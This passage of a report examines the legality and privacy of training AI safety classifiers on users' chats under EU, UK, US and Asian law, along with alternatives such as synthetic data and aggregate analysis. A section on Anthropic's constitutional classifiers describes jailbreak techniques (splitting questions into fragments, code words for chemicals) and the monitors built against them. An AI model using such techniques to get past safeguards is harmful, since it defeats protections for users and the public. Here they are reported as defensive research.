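The research exception is the most promising alternative to consent. A study of how people disclose suicidal thoughts, with an ethics review and published results, could well qualify in some countries. Routine improvement of a commercial chatbot looks much more like product development, even if the company calls it "AI safety research".

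In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne read Article 9 less strictly and refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court relied on the exception for public information to allow the use of sensitive information that users had posted about themselves. For information about other people, it borrowed from a ruling on search engines and held that the ban applied only once that person asked Meta to act.

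That reasoning does not extend easily to self-harm chats, because they are private and because a developer building a self-harm classifier searches for them based on what they reveal about someone's mental health. Meta was collecting posts in general, and some happened to be sensitive.

A strict reading of Article 9 would cause problems outside training too. A chatbot cannot answer a question about depression, and a classifier cannot trigger a helpline message, without using health data. If every such use needed explicit consent, a provider might have to interrupt someone in crisis with a consent form. Regulators could reasonably look for a way to permit the immediate response, but that would not justify keeping the chat for training, because the provider has time to ask for consent first.

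### Does a chat that suggests a crime count as offence data?

Article 10 of the GDPR allows a private company to use personal data "relating to criminal convictions and offences" only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. The restriction would matter a great deal to providers if it covered every chat in which someone appears to plan or admit a crime.

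The wording of Article 10 leaves room for argument about what it covers. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that it covers information about criminal proceedings, even if they did not lead to a conviction. But a user who tells a chatbot that he has been stealing from his employer may never face any proceedings. His chat falls outside Article 10 on a narrow reading, because no authority has accused him, but within it on a broad one, because an admission of theft plainly relates to an offence and could harm him as much as an official record if it leaked.

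In one example, the CNIL recommends using computer-generated images to train a system that detects weapons, partly because this avoids collecting data from which someone might presume that a person had committed an offence. The example shows that a regulator sees a risk in such data even without a conviction, though it does not settle whether Article 10 applies.

A chat that a reviewer has labelled as confirmed fraud is more likely to fall under Article 10 than the same chat without a label, because the company has recorded a judgement that an identifiable person committed an offence. A safety exception limited to confirmed misuse is fairer to people whom a classifier flags by mistake, but it may therefore need a specific authorisation in law that a looser exception could more plausibly avoid.

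Those authorisations vary by country. Irish law allows the use of offence data where necessary to prevent injury or damage, subject to safeguards. A provider could rely on this to investigate a threat against a named person, but would have to stretch the wording to cover training a model that might later prevent injury to someone unknown. Separating the chat from the account before labelling it would reduce the risk, but only full anonymisation would remove it.

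### The invented conversation, analysed twice

Suppose the provider wants to train both a self-harm classifier and its chatbot on the woman's chat, after she has opted out. These are the most likely answers under current EU law:

| Question | Training a self-harm classifier | Training the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training copy personal data? | Yes, while the provider can link it to her | Yes, for the same reason |
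| Could the finished model contain personal data? | Unlikely, if it returns only a score | More likely, because it generates text |
| Is the interest precise? | Yes | Only if the provider limits it to replies about self-harm |
| Are real chats necessary? | Arguably, if newer synthetic data also fall short | Harder to show, because clinicians can write prompts and ideal replies |
| Would she expect the training? | Probably not after opting out | Even less, as the same model has many other uses |
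| Does Article 9 allow it? | With explicit consent, or perhaps under national research law | With explicit consent; research is a weaker argument |
| Could the provider act on a later objection? | Often, by retraining a small model without the chat | Rarely before the next major training run |

Training the classifier is easier to justify under the legitimate interests test because its purpose is narrow, the evidence that real chats help is stronger, and it is less likely to reveal her words. If she had not opted out and the chat were not about health, these differences could decide whether training was lawful.

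Because the chat is about health, both uses are probably unlawful without her explicit consent. The provider could ask for it separately for each use once the crisis has passed.

Her consent would still not cover her sister's health data. Even removing the sister's details involves using health data, so the provider should do it quickly and let as few people as possible read them.

The two uses may also have different consequences if the provider goes ahead unlawfully. The EDPB considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the breach should not affect the lawfulness of operating it later. The provider could still be fined for the training but might be able to keep using the classifier. It would find that argument harder to make for a chatbot that had memorised some of her message.

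### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The data protection part is not yet law.

The Commission's proposal would have recognised AI development as a potential legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that controllers would still have had to pass a balancing test and offer an unconditional right to object. In April 2026 the member states opposed the new article, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The member states later changed course, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on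 21 October.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions would follow, so the text could still change considerably.

The Council's version contains a new Article 88bis, which would allow controllers to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. KIberblick, a more neutral commentator, expects the balancing test to remain, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes that test.

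KIberblick's reading better fits the Council's reference to existing law, but noyb has a strong point about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the existing right to object and duty to take protective measures, both of which would apply anyway. Under the Commission's unconditional right to object, a provider could not have used a safety exception to override an objection, whereas under the Council's version it could still try to show compelling grounds for doing so.

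The new exception for special category data would be narrow. KIberblick describes it as covering sensitive data that end up in a training set unintentionally. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

This exception would help a company that collects millions of ordinary chats and misses a few mentions of illness, but not one that searches for messages about suicide, because it chooses those messages for their sensitivity. A Council draft from May 2026 narrowed the exception further by excluding data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If the final law includes that limit, the exception will barely help anyone who trains on chat logs.

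The Council would also keep the existing definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an outside recipient who could not identify anyone, much as in *EDPS v SRB*. But KIberblick notes that a company working on the controller's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. Such companies should include most firms that a provider hires to label chats.

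### How UK law differs

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. The most important one for safety systems is a new legal basis, recognised legitimate interests, which lets organisations use personal data for listed purposes without a balancing test. The list includes preventing or detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

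The use still has to be necessary, and people can still object. A provider could make a good case for using this basis to investigate suspected fraud. It could also argue that training a fraud classifier is necessary to detect crime, though it would have to explain why synthetic data or chats from willing users were not enough. Training a chatbot to give better answers in general would not qualify.

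UK law also deals more clearly with chats that suggest a crime. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines offence data to include the alleged commission of an offence, so a chat that a reviewer has labelled as fraud probably counts. But the Act allows the use of such data where it is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts and asking for consent would defeat that purpose. If a provider asked a fraudster for consent, he might well change his methods, so the condition fits some misuse chats fairly closely.

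UK law on health data is closer to the EU's, because a recognised legitimate interest does not remove the extra protection. The 2018 Act permits some use of health data to safeguard people at risk, whether a particular individual or a type of person, so a provider might claim that training a self-harm classifier protects suicidal people in general. But the provider would also need a good reason for acting without consent, such as that it could not reasonably be expected to obtain it. That is hard to argue when the provider could ask the woman the next time she signs in.

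The Act of 2025 may make it easier for providers to justify using chat logs as research. It confirms that scientific research can be commercial and privately funded, so a company's safety study could qualify. To use health data for research without consent, the company must also show that the work is in the public interest and unlikely to cause the person substantial damage or distress. In the invented case, the provider would have to consider how the woman might feel on learning that it had studied her message after she switched training off.

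## Law in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Asia

The United States has no general law like the GDPR that requires companies to establish a legal basis before using personal data. A US provider can usually train on chats unless it misleads its users or a special rule applies, such as one for chats about health or from children under 13. OpenAI faces privacy lawsuits over how much it collects and reads, but it also has a reason to examine more conversations because state attorneys general are suing it for not doing enough to protect users.

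### What the Federal Trade Commission can stop

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits to consumers or competition. A provider could argue that safer chatbots are such a benefit, but this argument would not excuse a false promise about privacy.

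In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on customers' data could be unfair or deceptive, especially if the change applied to data they already held. It had taken the same position in 2004, when it acted against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses, for promising not to rent out customers' details, then changing its policy and renting them out.

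Anthropic made its 2025 change to its training default openly, requiring existing users to respond to a pop-up. Its addition of "AI safety research" to its safety exception is easier to criticize as a quiet change, because the company did not list it in its own log of changes. The FTC would still have to show that the omission was likely to mislead people and that the change in wording mattered to them. Its case would be stronger if Anthropic had applied the wider wording to chats flagged under the older wording.

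The FTC can also make a company delete models it built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had allegedly used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures and the resulting models and algorithms. A 2022 settlement required something similar of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data its app had collected from children without parental consent.

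The closest precedent for chat review is the FTC's 2023 case against Ring, which makes home security cameras. The agency alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring's terms mentioned product improvement, but the FTC did not consider that adequate notice of human review. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

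OpenAI could argue that its practices differ from Ring's, because it removes usernames before contractors see a chat and its help page on data access mentions service providers. But Ring's customers had also accepted terms that gave the company broad rights, so the case shows the risk of relying on a general clause about improving the product.

These cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the FTC's theory at trial. Deletion would also be a more awkward remedy for a safety system, because users in crisis could lose a useful protection if the FTC made a provider delete its self-harm classifier immediately. The agency could instead let the provider run the classifier for a limited period while training a replacement on lawfully obtained data.

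Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency does not have to agree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed the complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024). In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they monitored harm to children and how they used or shared personal information from conversations. A company that monitors conversations more closely to protect children may increase the risk to users' privacy.

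### State privacy law and health data

The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to a general privacy law. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, and to stop a company from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. It does not give adults a general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats, so the training opt-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic offer go further than the Act's opt-out.

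Unless consumers consent, the Act's regulations let a company use their data only for purposes they would reasonably expect or that are compatible with the context in which the company collected it. The woman in the invented case could argue that she did not expect the company to train on her chats after she had turned training off. But individuals can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, so she would normally have to rely on a state regulator to bring her case.

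The Act also lets a company refuse a deletion request if it reasonably needs the data for "security and integrity", which the Act defines to include resisting fraud and ensuring people's physical safety. This exception could justify keeping a threat against a named person while the company investigates. It less clearly justifies keeping a chat for years because the chat might improve a classifier.

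California also treats data as de-identified only if the company publicly commits not to re-identify it, with a narrow exception for testing its de-identification methods. OpenAI makes this commitment. Anthropic reserves the right to link flagged content back to an account, so it would struggle to claim that this content falls outside the Act.

Washington State has a stricter rule for health data. Its My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, requires consent to process health data beyond what is needed to provide a service the consumer requested. The Act covers mental health, and residents can sue under it. It exempts work to prevent or detect fraud and other illegal activity, but a message about suicidal thoughts is not evidence of a crime. If the woman lived in Seattle, the provider would probably need her separate consent to train on her chat.

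### Children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows the child's age. In 2025 the FTC tightened the rule that implements the Act, and most companies had to comply by 22 April 2026. Companies must now get separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. Companies also may not keep children's data indefinitely.

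The separate consent requirement applies to disclosure, so it does not cover every case in which a provider trains its own model. A contractor that only supports the provider's internal operations may not count as a third party. The Act does not protect anyone aged 13 or over.

A proposed class action filed on 13 October 2026 relies on contract law to cover both groups. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as two Hawaii children aged 12 and 16. Their parent argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. The complaint alleges that children can open an account by giving a name, saying they are at least 13 and clicking "Continue". It also alleges that OpenAI trained its models on their data without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

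If the court agrees that the terms are void, OpenAI will lose its simplest evidence that children accepted the training. The plaintiffs would still need to establish a legal wrong and a right to a remedy, because US law doesn't require consent for every use of data. They claim unjust enrichment and want an equity stake in OpenAI. That demand is ambitious, but it addresses the problem that returning the chats would not remove their value from the trained models.

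### The suit over human review

Law360 reports that two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations. They say "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Of the proposed class actions, this one most closely matches Cox's report that contractors on Project Lily read and criticised real chats. The claims are unproven, and a judge would have to certify the class before the two users could represent others.

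The allegation is that OpenAI deceived users and lacked their consent. OpenAI's obvious reply to both points is that its help page disclosed that staff and service providers may access content. The court may then have to decide whether an ordinary user would have seen that page and understood it to mean that contractors read chats to improve ChatGPT's style.

In a separate case about the alleged disclosure of a user's prompts, OpenAI argued that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). A court could accept that argument even though clicking to accept a policy is poor evidence of morally meaningful consent. The argument would be weaker if contractors read a user's chat for training after she had opted out.

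### Wiretap law and chatbots

Wiretap laws can expose companies to expensive privacy claims. The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting the contents of a communication, but usually allows it if one party consents. California's Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone's consent, and it allows damages of $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss. A class action for a million users can therefore threaten a company with enormous damages without proof that each user lost money.

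In 2023 users argued that OpenAI had broken wiretap laws by collecting what they entered into ChatGPT and into other sites that used its technology, according to Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*. The claim about ChatGPT itself is harder to make, mainly because a chatbot provider is the intended recipient of what people type. A recipient does not intercept a message by reading it, and usually does not intercept it by showing it to someone else later.

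Recent suits focus on third parties that receive the text as the user sends it. In May 2026 Saje Lim, a California resident, alleged that tracking code on ChatGPT's website had sent users' queries to Meta and Google. Her suit was one of the first in federal court over disclosing what people tell chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). On 13 May her law firm filed a similar suit, *Couture v. OpenAI*, in another federal court in California. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) notes that the proposed class includes everyone in the United States who has used the ChatGPT website.

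Neither case is about safety training, but a related group of suits is closer to it. Companies increasingly use AI tools that transcribe customer calls and suggest replies, and plaintiffs argue that the suppliers of these tools are eavesdropping. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that many, but not all, recent rulings on whether such suits can go ahead have favoured the plaintiffs.

Courts disagree about when a supplier counts as an outsider. Some treat it as an extension of the company that hired it, much like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it could use the conversation that way, whether or not it does. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California took the second approach in 2025 and let the case continue because Google allegedly could use callers' conversations to improve its own models.

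A provider that sends live chats to another company's self-harm classifier exposes itself to a wiretap claim if the contract lets that company train its own products on the text. A contract that forbids such training would reduce the risk considerably. A claim over contractors who read stored chats days later is less likely, because wiretap laws mainly cover communications in transit.

### The attorneys general want more protection

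On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as false claims of safety. The suits allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that users can easily get around its guardrails. Florida had brought similar claims on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), so courts in nine states may now consider much the same questions.

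The same suits allege that OpenAI took and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana also brings claims under state privacy law. OpenAI could respond by checking ages and looking harder for signs of distress, but both usually involve processing more information about users.

A company can meet both demands by scanning a child's message and showing a helpline without keeping the text for training. The demands conflict when the classifier misses such messages and the company wants examples to fix it. The attorneys general could then criticise the company either for leaving the fault in place or for training on messages from a child in crisis to correct it.

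California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to protect users but does not require them to hand over chats. Operators must have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report how often they referred users to crisis services, and those reports may not contain personal information.

### The New York Times and 20 million chats

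A court can order a provider to hand stored conversations to someone else. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

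The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The dispute then narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the Times refused. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

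OpenAI had warned Wang that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of chats without first showing that they were relevant. It pointed out in its letter, quoted in Willison (2025), that courts don't let people who sue Google search through millions of strangers' Gmail accounts. The publishers had a reasonable answer. Chats that did not reproduce their articles could also matter, because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, and because a court can't judge how common copying was from the copies alone.

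The order allowed only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants to see the chats, and they could not make them public. But if even 0.05% of the conversations showed signs of suicidal thinking, the share OpenAI estimated for individual messages, the sample would include about 10,000 such conversations. The people who wrote them had no connection to the lawsuit and no practical chance to object. The copyright case was awaiting a ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

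Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all these data. That is too harsh when a company needs the records for safety, but he is right that a court cannot order the disclosure of a chat that no longer exists.

Litigants could have even more reason to seek a safety training set. Suppose a family sues because a chatbot failed to respond to a relative's suicidal messages. Their lawyers could reasonably ask for the chats used to train the classifier, to see whether the provider knew the classifier missed similar cases. Those chats would be far more sensitive than a random sample, and their labels would make them easy to search. The provider could not simply delete them once it expected the lawsuit, because US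 courts can punish a party for destroying relevant evidence.

### Child sexual abuse material

The user's consent hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, because U.S. federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024 this duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report.

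The law does not require providers to search for this material, but many do. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag for manual review and reporting, even for business customers whose prompts it otherwise does not store. Human review can affect whether police need a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that investigators had needed one to open files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed.

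The provider must preserve the contents of the report for a year after submitting it. It may keep them longer to reduce online child sexual exploitation, but must store them securely and limit who can see them. Outside these arrangements, knowingly possessing child sexual abuse images is a serious crime, with no general exception for AI research.

This makes training an image detector legally risky. The permission to keep reported images longer does not expressly allow anyone to copy them into a training set. A provider could argue that the permission covers training a detector because doing so reduces exploitation, but a cautious company would want clear legal authority before relying on that argument.

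Developers have safer options. They can compare uploads with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known images without holding the images themselves. For new images, they can combine a model that detects adult content, trained on lawful material, with one that estimates age, or use a tool from a specialist organisation that works with the authorities. The combined approach may make more mistakes, particularly with older teenagers, because neither model is trained on the material it is meant to find.

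A developer can also acquire illegal images by accident. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material among the images listed in LAION-5B, a large public dataset for training image models. A company that adds flagged uploads to a general training set without careful screening runs the same risk.

The U.S. federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material, so a provider can generally train a classifier on a text chat in which an adult asks how to groom a child. The provider may still have to report the chat, and obscenity law can apply to some writing. The main constraints on using such text are the victim's privacy and the effect on reviewers.

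### Canada, Brazil, South Korea and China

These four countries have general data protection laws, and all four give consent a larger role than US federal law does.

| | Main measure | Status | Rule that matters most for flagged chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Joint investigation of OpenAI | Opened in April 2023 and extended to three provincial regulators that May | Consent counts only if people can be expected to understand the consequences |
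| Brazil | Suspension of Meta's AI training | Imposed in July 2024 and lifted that August, with conditions | Legitimate interests cannot justify using health data |
| South Korea | Guidance on generative AI | Issued in August 2025; not binding | Reuse must fit the original purpose or have a new legal basis |
| China | Rules on human-like AI services | Draft issued in December 2025; rules on generative AI in force since 2023 | The draft requires separate consent to train on conversations |

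Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI after a complaint that it had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent. The commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta then set out to examine whether OpenAI had obtained valid consent, whether it had been open about its practices, and whether a reasonable person would consider its purposes appropriate, a test that applies even if the user consented.

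Canadian federal law also has a research exception that would suit some safety work. A company may use personal information without consent for scholarly research if the research cannot succeed without it, asking for consent is impracticable, and the company keeps the information confidential. The company must also tell the privacy commissioner before it starts, whereas Anthropic's clause on "AI safety research" does not require notice to any outsider. A chatbot company would still struggle to show that asking its own users for consent is impracticable.

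In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on posts and photos from its services or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The case did not involve chatbot conversations. The authority objected to Meta's legal basis, its weak explanations, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data. It lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users directly and make it simpler to object, including for people without accounts. It kept the ban on using the data of under-18s until it reached a final decision.

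The right of people without accounts to object could help someone like the woman's sister, though she would have to know that a chat mentioned her. Brazilian law is stricter about the woman's own message. It permits the use of health data to protect someone's life or physical safety, which fits showing a helpline banner much better than later training on the message. Its research exception covers public bodies and nonprofits, so a commercial provider could not easily use it.

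In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won (roughly $90,000) for training its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages from about 600,000 people. They had uploaded the messages to the company's apps, one of which analysed romantic relationships. The company's policy mentioned developing new services, but the regulator found that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data.

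The 2025 guidance applies similar reasoning to generative AI. A company may reuse its customers' data without new consent if the new use falls within the original purpose or is reasonably related to it. Otherwise it needs another legal basis, and Korean law normally requires separate consent for health data. A provider could plausibly argue that training a fraud detector is related to running a safe chatbot, but it could not use that argument to justify training on a message about suicide.

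The Korean regulator also anticipated the dispute over Project Lily. After inspecting several AI services, including OpenAI's, it recommended in March 2024 that companies clearly tell users if people review their prompts, and that they make prompts easy to delete. Such a notice on ChatGPT's main screen would have answered much of the criticism in 2026.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid providers from unlawfully keeping prompts that could identify a user. A 2024 technical standard calls for users to be able to reach a training opt-out within four clicks of the main screen. The December 2025 draft goes further for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Their providers could not train on conversations or sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent, unless another law allowed it. The draft contains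 no general exception for safety training.

If a user explicitly threatens suicide, the same draft would require a person to take over the conversation and the provider to notify a guardian or emergency contact. Under those rules, the provider in the invented case might have to interrupt the woman's chat and phone her sister, but it could not train a classifier on the conversation without the woman's consent.

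## Building safety systems with less access to private conversations

A developer that cannot or will not train on a user's chats still needs examples. It can have a model write them, or collect chats from people who agree to share them. It can also study conversations in aggregate, or have software scan them in storage that its employees cannot open. Synthetic data have worked well for training weapons classifiers, but there is much less evidence that they work for training classifiers to detect messages about suicide. Some uses of real conversations, such as finding the cases a classifier missed, have no good substitute yet.

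### Synthetic data and the weapons classifiers

Anthropic's synthetic method starts with a "constitution", a written list of what a classifier should allow and block. The list might allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how a model then wrote examples of both allowed and blocked prompts and replies. Software translated these into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read Claude's reply as it appeared, so that the second classifier could stop the reply partway through.

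When a model writes the training examples, no user's chat goes into the training set, so labellers cannot recognise anyone and a leak would expose only invented text. However, the model may have learned from people's conversations, so the method is not completely independent of users.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people tried to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that worked on all ten. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

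A revised version did better in that respect. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The system refused an extra 0.38% of Claude's ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. A model also wrote the test prompts, so the 4.4% figure may understate how often real attacks would succeed. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

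Anthropic also learned from attacks that it had not anticipated in its constitution. Some attackers split a dangerous question into harmless-looking fragments and had Claude reassemble them. Others got Claude to use innocent code words for chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless on its own. The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 therefore reads each reply together with its prompt. It also starts with a check of Claude's internal activity that uses little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness.

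This is a good result for privacy as well as safety, because Anthropic learned how people disguise their intentions from paid volunteers.

### Can a model imitate distress?

Distress is harder to define in a written rule than a weapon. A model asked for a suicidal message will readily write "I don't want to be here any more", but the woman in the invented case writes about her sister's recovery and "Friday, after my shift". A developer can also ask for indirect messages, but will mostly get the kinds it thought to request.

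Zhuoyan Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared classifiers trained on real and model-written text across ten tasks. Classifiers trained on synthetic text came closest to matching those trained on real text on fairly objective tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and did worse on subjective ones, such as recognising irony or humour. Recognising despair in an ordinary sentence is probably closer to recognising irony. The gap may have narrowed since the experiment, which used GPT-3.5, because current models write far more convincing text. The more useful finding today is that showing the generator some real examples usually helped. A few hundred donated messages might therefore improve thousands of synthetic ones.

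Fraud is a different problem because a fraudulent request can be word for word the same as a legitimate one. An accountant and a thief might both ask for a polite email about an overdue invoice. Better examples, real or synthetic, won't help a classifier that sees only that request. It also needs the person's other requests, which is why providers want to keep conversations long enough to compare them.

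### Conversations that people agreed to share

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best-known attempt to collect chats openly. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT models through a website in exchange for users' conversations. Visitors had to accept an agreement about collecting, using and sharing the data, then confirm their choice in a second step. The researchers recorded the conversations along with a scrambled version of each user's IP address, their approximate location and some details of their browser.

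The collection contains about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 addresses, in 68 languages. Automated tools marked just over 10% of users' messages as toxic, which makes the collection valuable for safety work. The researchers published the less toxic conversations freely and required people to apply for access to the full set.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) relied on a less prominent form of consent, in which users accepted terms that allowed the release of their conversations. The dataset contains a million conversations with 25 models from the Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers kept the unsafe conversations so that others could study them, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the total. They also used some of the data to train a small moderation model, which performed about as well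 as GPT-4 on a difficult test.

Both groups received something in return for their data and could see that they were using a research service, which makes their agreement more meaningful than accepting a clause in ChatGPT's or Claude's terms. But they could not agree on behalf of anyone they wrote about. Publication is also a much larger request than training, because the researchers cannot get a chat back once strangers have downloaded it.

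Personal details also remained in the data. The LMSYS researchers replaced names with placeholders but promised only their best effort. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a second detector still flagged possible personal details in most of the WildChat conversations it checked.

The people missing from these collections matter even more for safety training. Visitors to a research demonstration are likely to be programmers, students and AI enthusiasts. Someone who turns to a familiar app in the middle of the night is unlikely to use a research demonstration, and someone worried about her employer may refuse to publish her chat. If WildChat's users had resembled ChatGPT's in a typical week, about 300 would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be enough to roughly test a classifier, but too few to train one in 68 languages.

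People could be asked to donate one edited conversation, which would be used for only one classifier and not published. This is a much smaller request than WildChat's, so more people in distress would probably agree to it.

### Studying conversations in aggregate

Many safety questions concern groups of users. A provider may want to know whether a new scam is spreading or whether its classifier keeps flagging nurses. Anthropic built Clio to answer such questions without having staff read through individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its main steps:

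1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as the user's task, leaving out personal details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, then groups them into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and summary, again without personal details.
4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
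5. Clio arranges the clusters into broader groups, which analysts explore on a map.

The woman's chat might be summarized as "user discusses suicidal thoughts and a relative's recovery", then grouped into a cluster called "seeking support during a mental health crisis". The analyst would see the cluster's title and size, but not the summary of her chat.

Clio recovered the right topic for 94% of conversations in a synthetic test with known answers. It has also helped find faults in Anthropic's classifiers, which had missed some harmful requests that involved translation and had wrongly flagged job seekers working on their own CVs and players discussing combat in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Clio also revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. For safety work of this kind, authorised staff can trace a cluster of conversations back to the accounts, so Clio does not always keep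 users anonymous.

Its privacy also depends on models following instructions. If one leaves an unusual job title in a summary, the auditing model has to detect it. Anthropic's tests found very little private information in the final output, but they cannot guarantee that none will appear.

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide a privacy guarantee through differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it chooses keywords for each group. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone, so it cannot copy sentences from anyone's chat.

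The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio. An attack that tried to tell whether a particular chat was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system, where guessing would score 0.5. Both systems leaked little in this test, so the practical difference was small. Urania's summaries lost detail, but AI judges sometimes preferred them, perhaps because short lists of keywords produced clearer descriptions.

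The noise matters more for rare cases. Suppose a provider counts users who show signs of suicidal planning and adds noise with a typical size of about 14, which corresponds to an ε of 0.1 for that one count. This would make no difference to an estimate of 1.35 million, but the same amount of noise would hide a group of eight people testing a new way to make a chatbot plan an attack. Clio's minimum cluster size also hides small groups. Both systems are therefore better suited to common problems than to the rare ones a safety team also has to worry about.

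### A trend is not a training example

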